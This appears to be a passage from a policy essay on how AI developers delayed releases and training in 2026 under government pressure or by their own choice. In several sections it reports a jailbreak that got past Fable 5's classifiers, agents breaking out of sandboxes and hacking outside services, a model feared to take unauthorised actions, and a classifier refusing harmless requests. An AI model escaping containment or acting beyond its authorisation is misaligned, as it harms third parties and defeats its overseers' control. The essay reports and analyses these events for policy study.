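This research suggests developers may do only as much as they need to avoid a law. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) modelled companies that publish information for investors. They found that voluntary disclosures were mostly just enough to deter regulation. In many cases, companies could deter it only if some disclosed more than others, which tempts each company to leave the work to the rest. Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups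 less keen on strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. A pause could satisfy legislators without lasting long enough for a proper review.

A threat can also destroy an agreement, as Meyer found in European freight transport (*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, 2012). By 1997 companies that combined road and rail transport had provisionally agreed on a standard container that would hold up to 33 of the pallets common in Europe, compared with 25 for a similar international container. In 2003 the European Commission proposed to recognise the design officially and hinted that it might later pressure everyone to use it.

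The hint backfired because it was credible. Barge, road and shipping companies had mostly ignored the talks, but now they had a reason to stop a standard that might be forced on them. Some joined the committee and broke up its majority. Others lobbied the European Parliament and national governments, whose consent the Commission needed. The Commission withdrew its proposal in 2008.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A factory can cut its emissions alone, whereas a common container requires companies with different interests to agree on one design. A pause falls in between, because each developer can stop alone but may achieve little unless the others stop too. Meyer thinks self-regulation depends on a small, like-minded group, which fits the early days of genetic engineering and academic cryptography. In the experiments on environmental programmes, however, the effects were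 strongest when the whole industry joined. A group small enough to agree easily may therefore be too small to satisfy the public or to stop the dangerous work.

Börzel points out that the theory also leaves a difficulty for weak governments, which most need voluntary cooperation but have the least power to encourage it. In *Governance without a state*, Börzel and Risse (2010) argue that other pressures can encourage it instead. The clone and GM cases give this some support, since officials with weak legal powers obtained years of delay from companies that needed to win over buyers.

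Scholars disagree about whether officials should use threats this way. Tim Wu, an American law professor, defends them in fast-changing industries, where a formal rule might rest on too little information. Brito (2014) replied that this view was wrong and dangerous. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, accepts that threats can be effective but worries that officials often make them in private, and wants more openness about routine contacts between regulators and companies. His definition of a threat can include a mere suggestion from an official with power over the listener. In the 1970s the chairman of the US broadcasting regulator pressed television companies to adopt a "family hour". The chairman later described his approach as "Here are some thoughts I have", but the broadcasters complied quickly. Under Álvarez Ugarte's definition, many of the requests in the table were threats,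 even if officials phrased them politely.

Case studies of scientific restraint give more weight to conviction, as Cook-Deegan's does for the biologists of 1974. Katja Grace, of the forecasting group AI Impacts, has written case studies of Szilard's secrecy and the Asilomar conference. Her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists technologies that people have chosen not to pursue despite their apparent value, including human cloning. It also argues that people are too quick to assume that competitors must race, since whether they must depends on what each would gain by winning. Both points are compatible with the shadow of hierarchy, but they count against the idea that restraint requires a threat of law.

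### What the record cannot separate

Several of the six explanations often apply to the same case. The government that might have restricted Planet's images was also a major customer, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Planet feared an order or a lost contract. IBM's managers may have valued the NSA's advice, worried about export licences or agreed that the attack was dangerous. In 1940 the war both strengthened norms and removed rivals.

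Conviction is especially hard to measure because developers who want to look responsible will describe their concern for others in much the same words as those who feel it. Cases in which concern for others conflicted with self-interest are more informative, but there are few of them. Scientists who held back safe results at little loss to themselves, or companies that waited while their product was not ready, reveal little about how much they would sacrifice to prevent harm.

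The known cases are a biased selection, which also makes it harder to tell why developers complied. Comparing more of them would not fix this, because a developer that gave in to a private threat may appear to have cooperated freely.

Cases in which one person answered the same request differently when something changed are more helpful. Fermi withheld the carbon figure when Pegram asked but not when Szilard did, so the requester's standing probably made the difference. Fouchier's reversal over the export licence points just as clearly to legal penalties. Each comparison isolates one pressure fairly well, but only for one scientist, and neither man had shareholders or customers to answer to.

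## What happened when the US government asked AI developers to wait?

In June 2026 the US government interrupted launches by two frontier AI developers, both of which answer to shareholders and customers. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models. About two weeks later it asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of a model of similar ability, and OpenAI agreed. Until then, officials had mostly tested models under agreements that left the launch date to the company.

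### The testing agreements

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary promises from leading AI developers to test their systems before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the government run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is now responsible for this work. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

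On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A company may provide a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, which shows testers what the model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards.

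These terms give the government access to a model, but they do not seem to require the company to wait for test results. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years when officials used export law to stop its new models in June 2026. Officials probably would not have needed export law if the testing agreement had let them halt a release.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. The company had not trained it specifically to do this. California Insider quotes its explanation that the abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements helped the model both repair flaws and exploit them. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI,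 Anthropic released the model only to selected partners that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

Anthropic apparently restricted the model without a government request. Two months later, officials asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

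According to California Insider, the federal government did not directly acknowledge the risks until almost a month later, when CAISI announced the May agreements. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed a new policy on advanced models, which would mean these private talks began around 21 April. The talks involved the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, and went ahead even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February.

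### The order of 2 June

The White House had invited leading AI executives to attend President Trump's signing of an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing from the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

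Trump signed an order in private on 2 June. BGR calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical. Axios reports that infighting among officials over how restrictive and how compulsory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark that tests how capable a model is at cyber operations. A model that passes a threshold score is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

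The other was a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark is secret, so developers cannot test their own models against it and have to ask the government to find out whether a model they are still building would be covered. If it would be, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early and use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

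Under the order, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, though press reports often say they end at public release. The public would normally get the model later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. A company that follows the whole procedure could therefore wait well over a month before releasing its model to the public.

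The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. An essay in Just Security points out that the President could not have created compulsory licensing with this order anyway, because he would have needed a supporting statute and the order cites none.

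Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, noted that the order contains no penalty for staying out. But they warned that a company that did so might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or be chosen as a trusted partner that receives new models early. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

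### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like attempts to attack computers. Anthropic made the classifiers strict enough to catch slightly disguised harmful requests, which meant they also blocked many harmless ones.

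The US government had already helped test these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them in the weeks before the launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

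After the launch, the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Quartz (2026) puts the notice at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

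Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with officials and Amazon. It repeated the report's tasks on other models and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

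The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about nineteen days offline. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Most international Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

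Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For future models that significantly advanced capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to both the models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help the testers. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its findings about attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work, and it is unclear which promises officials had demanded.

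The new classifier inconvenienced customers by interrupting harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did. Some users also complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology.

### Was the directive justified?

The letter of 12 June gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have had to infer the government's reasons. The case for acting is stronger than Anthropic's first statement suggested. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added, and Anthropic expected hundreds of millions of people to have access to it. Within three days, researchers at another company had found a way past those safeguards. Officials could not immediately know whether the same method, or a small variation on it, would unlock much more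 of what the model could do.

Anthropic had also said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic could reverse a mistaken shutdown, because it runs Fable 5 on servers it controls, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a bank. Even the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

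Anthropic's first objection was to the evidence. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, attackers could easily get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn.

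Anthropic also objected to the standard. Every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, and it argued that if one such gap justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. Finally, it objected to the procedure, because officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that made the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

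The comparison with other models is the most persuasive of these points, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Anthropic completed much of this work after the directive, so officials who had just seen the Amazon report did not have those results. That makes a halt of a few days easier to defend than one of two and a half weeks. Anthropic also says that the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

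Export control was an awkward way to prevent misuse because it restricts access by nationality, which is a weak predictor of who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationalities, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's own foreign engineers lost access. The directive removed the danger that worried officials only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

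### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI began showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

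Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, wanted OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, and asked it to do so. They made the request because the framework for testing new models was not ready. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

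On Wednesday 24 June Altman discussed the model with Lutnick. Axios' source says Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware cites sources who describe the call as a warning not to release the model without prior approval. The two accounts could both be true, because the Commerce Secretary had shut down a competitor's product twelve days earlier, so even a mildly stated preference could have sounded like a warning. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati broke the story the next day in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, which described growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models.

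OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for around 20 companies. Axios reports that the government approved each one, and Tom's Hardware also describes access as case by case. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Altman seems to have seen the government's role as approval. According to the security news site teiss, he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, and added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

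OpenAI disagreed with the government about the danger. It said that Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. OpenAI said it was complying because doing so was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also said that such a process should not become permanent.

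CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI announced a full launch late on Tuesday 7 July, and the model went on general release on Thursday 9 July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) cited a source who said the administration had given the company a "green light". The White House denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models.

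The request delayed OpenAI's general sales of the model by thirteen days. The delay is unusually easy to measure because Altman said on 26 June that OpenAI had planned an open launch for that day. It is less clear what the delay achieved, since Axios reported extra tests and meetings but no flaw that they exposed and no change to the model.

### How voluntary was OpenAI's agreement?

No order covered GPT-5.6, so the White House was right that OpenAI did not legally need permission. OpenAI's decision is therefore a clear example of a developer voluntarily withholding a model for government review. The Commerce Department also had a reserve power that it had just used against OpenAI's closest rival, over a model that both OpenAI and the administration considered about as capable as GPT-5.6, according to Quartz.

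The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited launch. The essay argues that the June order really created an involuntary approval system, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that the directive against Anthropic works as an implicit threat to every later model, and that OpenAI must have noticed it.

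The timing only partly supports this. OpenAI was already showing the government its model before 12 June, and it had promised to follow the executive order a week before the directive. It would probably have let officials test GPT-5.6 even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale. Its acceptance of the customer list is harder to explain without the directive, since OpenAI had not expected that condition and said publicly that it disliked it.

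In the simple model of one developer's choice, the directive raised p, OpenAI's estimate of the chance that officials would punish a refusal. It also showed how large the loss, L, could be, because Anthropic had lost all its users of Fable 5, not just the foreign ones. OpenAI expected the delay to last a couple of weeks, so even a fairly small chance of a similar directive would have made waiting the better choice. OpenAI also hoped that waiting would lead to a predictable process for its later models.

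Waiting was easier for OpenAI at first because Fable 5 was also offline on 26 June, so customers could not switch to it. They could once Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but OpenAI waited another eight days with GPT-5.6 still restricted. Chinese companies, which American officials could not ask to stop, were also releasing increasingly capable open models that anyone can download and run.

OpenAI's managers may have agreed that a model this capable deserved more tests, so none of this proves that the company gave in to a threat. But the administration had asked for a delay only after showing what it could do to a company that had already launched, so there is no way to know how OpenAI would have responded to the same request in May.

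### The unpublished framework

The government had until 1 August to finish the framework that OpenAI was hoping for. On 3 August a White House official said it had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that the companies had still not seen the details on the morning of 4 August, when officials were due to brief them. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

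Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the briefing, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Her colleague at Fortune, Nolan (2026), reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Google also attended and that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

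The public knows the framework's contents only through people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, which only their developer can run or license, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies share the review.

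One reported rule could hurt developers much more than the sales they lose while waiting. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access, which Nolan takes to mean the developer's own staff. AI companies use their newest models to write code and do research, so a month without one could slow down work on the next. The rule would also address the risks of a powerful model that a company uses internally but has not released, which most earlier proposals barely addressed.

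The framework excludes open models and reportedly contains no restrictions on them after release. Some people think this helps companies that are trying to catch up, since they avoid the review. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The exclusion is odd from a safety perspective, because review before release matters most for products that can't be recalled. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, as with Zimmermann's encryption program in 1991. The government may have concluded that the open models it worried about most were Chinese and would not be submitted anyway.

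The decision to keep the framework private drew criticism. The executive order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that officials do not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews so that the public can question them.

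Secrecy is also a problem for developers, because a small company that was not at the briefing cannot tell whether the scheme covers its next model or how to prepare for a review, while its largest competitors can. The Center for American Progress also warns that, without public rules, a president could quietly delay one company's model and let a favoured rival go ahead, or choose political allies as trusted partners. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

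In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. This matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

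### Reviews after GPT-5.6

Developers gave the government access to at least two later models before releasing them. On 21 July, while officials were still writing the framework, Google said it had given them early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini did not report whether officials asked Google to delay the model or how long the review took.

The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which presented a greater risk than GPT-5.6. It was the first model OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 2 September, in an interview with Lutnick, Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

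OpenAI began releasing Astra the next day, first to business users in a programme called Daybreak. It planned a version with added cyber safeguards for ChatGPT subscribers, and both versions block the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had requested no changes, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). That could mean OpenAI's safeguards were good or the review was not very thorough, and Brockman had a reason to prefer the first explanation.

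It is not clear how long the review took. OpenAI released Astra exactly thirty days after the August briefing, which left just enough time for a full-length review under the finished framework if OpenAI handed over the model on the day of the briefing. Officials may also have started earlier, as they did with GPT-5.6, or needed less time. Altman said the release had taken longer than he hoped, but some or all of the delay may have come from OpenAI's work to strengthen its own protections for a model at the critical level.

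## Which AI delays were the companies' own decisions?

Frontier AI developers also seem to have delayed work by their own decision, with no publicly known request from the government. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its strongest models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a new model. The companies' silence about weaknesses in widely used cryptography is a mixed case. They reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to tell the public, and reportedly stopped the research because the NSA asked them to.

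Companies held back models well before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No government had asked for the delay, and some researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was a similar decision about a far more capable model.

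### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). Separately, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its upcoming Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability. On 18 August it described its response to both developments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

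Right after the hack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on products for customers.

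OpenAI decided for itself what could restart. Staff reviewed the halted jobs one by one and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. The company also expanded its automatic monitoring of models in training. If an alarm suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the job. OpenAI did not mention consulting any official about the pause.

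On the weekend of 19 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. This time the company halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work on weaker models could continue.

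OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which again left the decision to the company. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, or eleven days. It had moved frontier training and testing into an offline environment and used its strongest models to attack the defences. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, those models looked for ways out of secure virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks.

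On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI announced that it was also delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against the risk of the model doing things nobody had authorised. The delay did not affect GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing earlier that month.

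The Associated Press report does not say how long the delay would last, who would end it, or whether OpenAI had consulted officials. By early December OpenAI was offering a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited about two months at most for a better model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused some advanced training over the summer and revealed this only afterwards. The company announced its next delay on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying it was holding back its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes two separate restrictions.

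Anthropic postponed the public release because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for a model this capable. It also limited, but did not stop, its employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring, because a model without adequate controls might take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

The delay was to last six weeks, and Amodei said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic would therefore judge its own progress. But it had also given outside evaluators, including the AI testing organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models, so the evaluators may be able to check some of its reasoning. Johnson does not report that Anthropic consulted the government about the delay.

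### Restraint or self-interest?

The pauses slowed research as well as sales, which is the best evidence of restraint. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring an activity added about 20 per cent to the computing it needed. Anthropic's limit on staff use probably slowed its research too. In August, OpenAI kept quiet about a training pause until it was over, which a company looking for publicity is unlikely to have done.

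But the companies also had selfish reasons to stop. After OpenAI's models had hacked five outside services, another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and government intervention. OpenAI had to repair its training systems whether or not it cared about anyone else's safety. The two training pauses therefore show that OpenAI would stop after a serious failure, but not that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused one.

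People have claimed that delays are publicity since GPT-2, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. The GPT-6.1 Astra announcement invites the same suspicion because it came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House. But OpenAI's explanation was not very flattering, since few businesses want to buy a model whose maker worries that it will exceed its instructions.

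A company could also present an ordinary late launch as caution, which is harder to rule out. Outsiders know the planned launch date for GPT-5.6, but not for GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's model. Anthropic itself estimated that it needs six more weeks, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready.

Anthropic openly intended its announcement partly as lobbying. In the same essay, Amodei suggested that new legislation could let CAISI decide when a pause in training was warranted. Less than a month earlier, a backlash against AI had helped shape the midterm elections, and the Democrats who won the House had promised to make AI regulation a priority. According to Johnson, Amodei also suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors overtook it, and that its pause was meant to nudge them towards a larger halt. OpenAI likewise says it will advocate international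 approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop" (OpenAI).

David Sacks, whose objections had reportedly held up the executive order in May, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. The proposals could have that effect, since established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than newcomers. But they do not show that the delay was insincere. A developer that expects to lose customers to rivals while it waits has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone, whether it cares mainly about safety or profit.

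The government may also have made requests that the public does not know about. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name any. If one of them was GPT-6.1 Astra or Anthropic's delayed model, the government was partly responsible for a delay that looks like the company's own choice.

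### The weaknesses in cryptography

The cryptographic findings are the clearest example of a hidden request. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are secure only while certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, so a faster way to solve one of them weakens every system that relies on it. The remedy is switching to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer algorithms that are based on different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers.

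According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on this kind of mathematics. Private talks had been under way since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal.

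*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, according to one of them, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

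The NSA has also shown the companies proposed rules. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman seemed comfortable with the government's role, saying on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision for the government. Reuters' sources said AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about the halt.

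### What the government and the companies said

On 2 December the NSA issued a notice to organisations that run national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes its main passages. The same day the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published a joint statement for a wider audience. Anthropic and OpenAI later issued their own, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. The government texts refer to AI as "SI", short for "super intelligence".

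| | NSA notice, 2 December | Three agencies, 2 December | Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the discoveries | Unnamed "frontier SI companies" | Unnamed American SI companies | Researchers at both companies, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| What they affect | Some cryptographic systems in use | Some cryptography in use | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but not the post-quantum standards |
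| How serious they are | "A significant threat", together with quantum computing | No "immediate and widespread threat" | Not "an immediate threat to the public" |
| What should happen | National security systems should speed up their move immediately | Industry and government should upgrade quickly | Everyone should follow the NSA's steps; both companies will move by mid-2027 |

The three texts are compatible but leave different impressions. The NSA was addressing people who protect secrets from foreign governments, and it warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The three agencies were trying not to alarm everyone else. Their wording still allows for an immediate but narrow threat, or one that becomes widespread later.

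The companies added the most information, explaining that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. But they did not mention that the government had asked them to stop the research. They argued that such research gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. In light of the Reuters report, their argument looks like a polite public disagreement with the NSA.

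The companies chose to look for weaknesses, while the government helped decide what the public would learn and asked for the research to stop. IBM similarly kept quiet about its encryption standard in the 1970s, but it did not tell the public that it was keeping an attack secret.

### Should they have published the details?

The strongest reason to withhold the method is that attackers might use it before defenders are ready, which is also the reason Google gave for hiding its quantum circuits. Encrypted messages that a foreign government has already recorded are a particular problem, because nobody can now protect them with a better algorithm, and they stay private only as long as the method stays unknown. Defenders also do not need the method to act, since the advice is to adopt the post-quantum standards either way.

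In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues that the government and the companies have said too little. Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms, so organisations cannot easily tell which systems to fix first. He fears that panic will push them into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems offline. NIST (2026), which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued a short statement on 3 December that did not name the algorithms either. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly. As he understands it, those who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

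He also distrusts the NSA, which might have known about these weaknesses for years and used them. Soghoian offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. But the IBM case gives some grounds for suspicion.

Meanwhile, clues have made the findings less secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, compared the flagged methods and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He thought RSA might be safe for a while. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. The *Financial Times* reported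 that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA.

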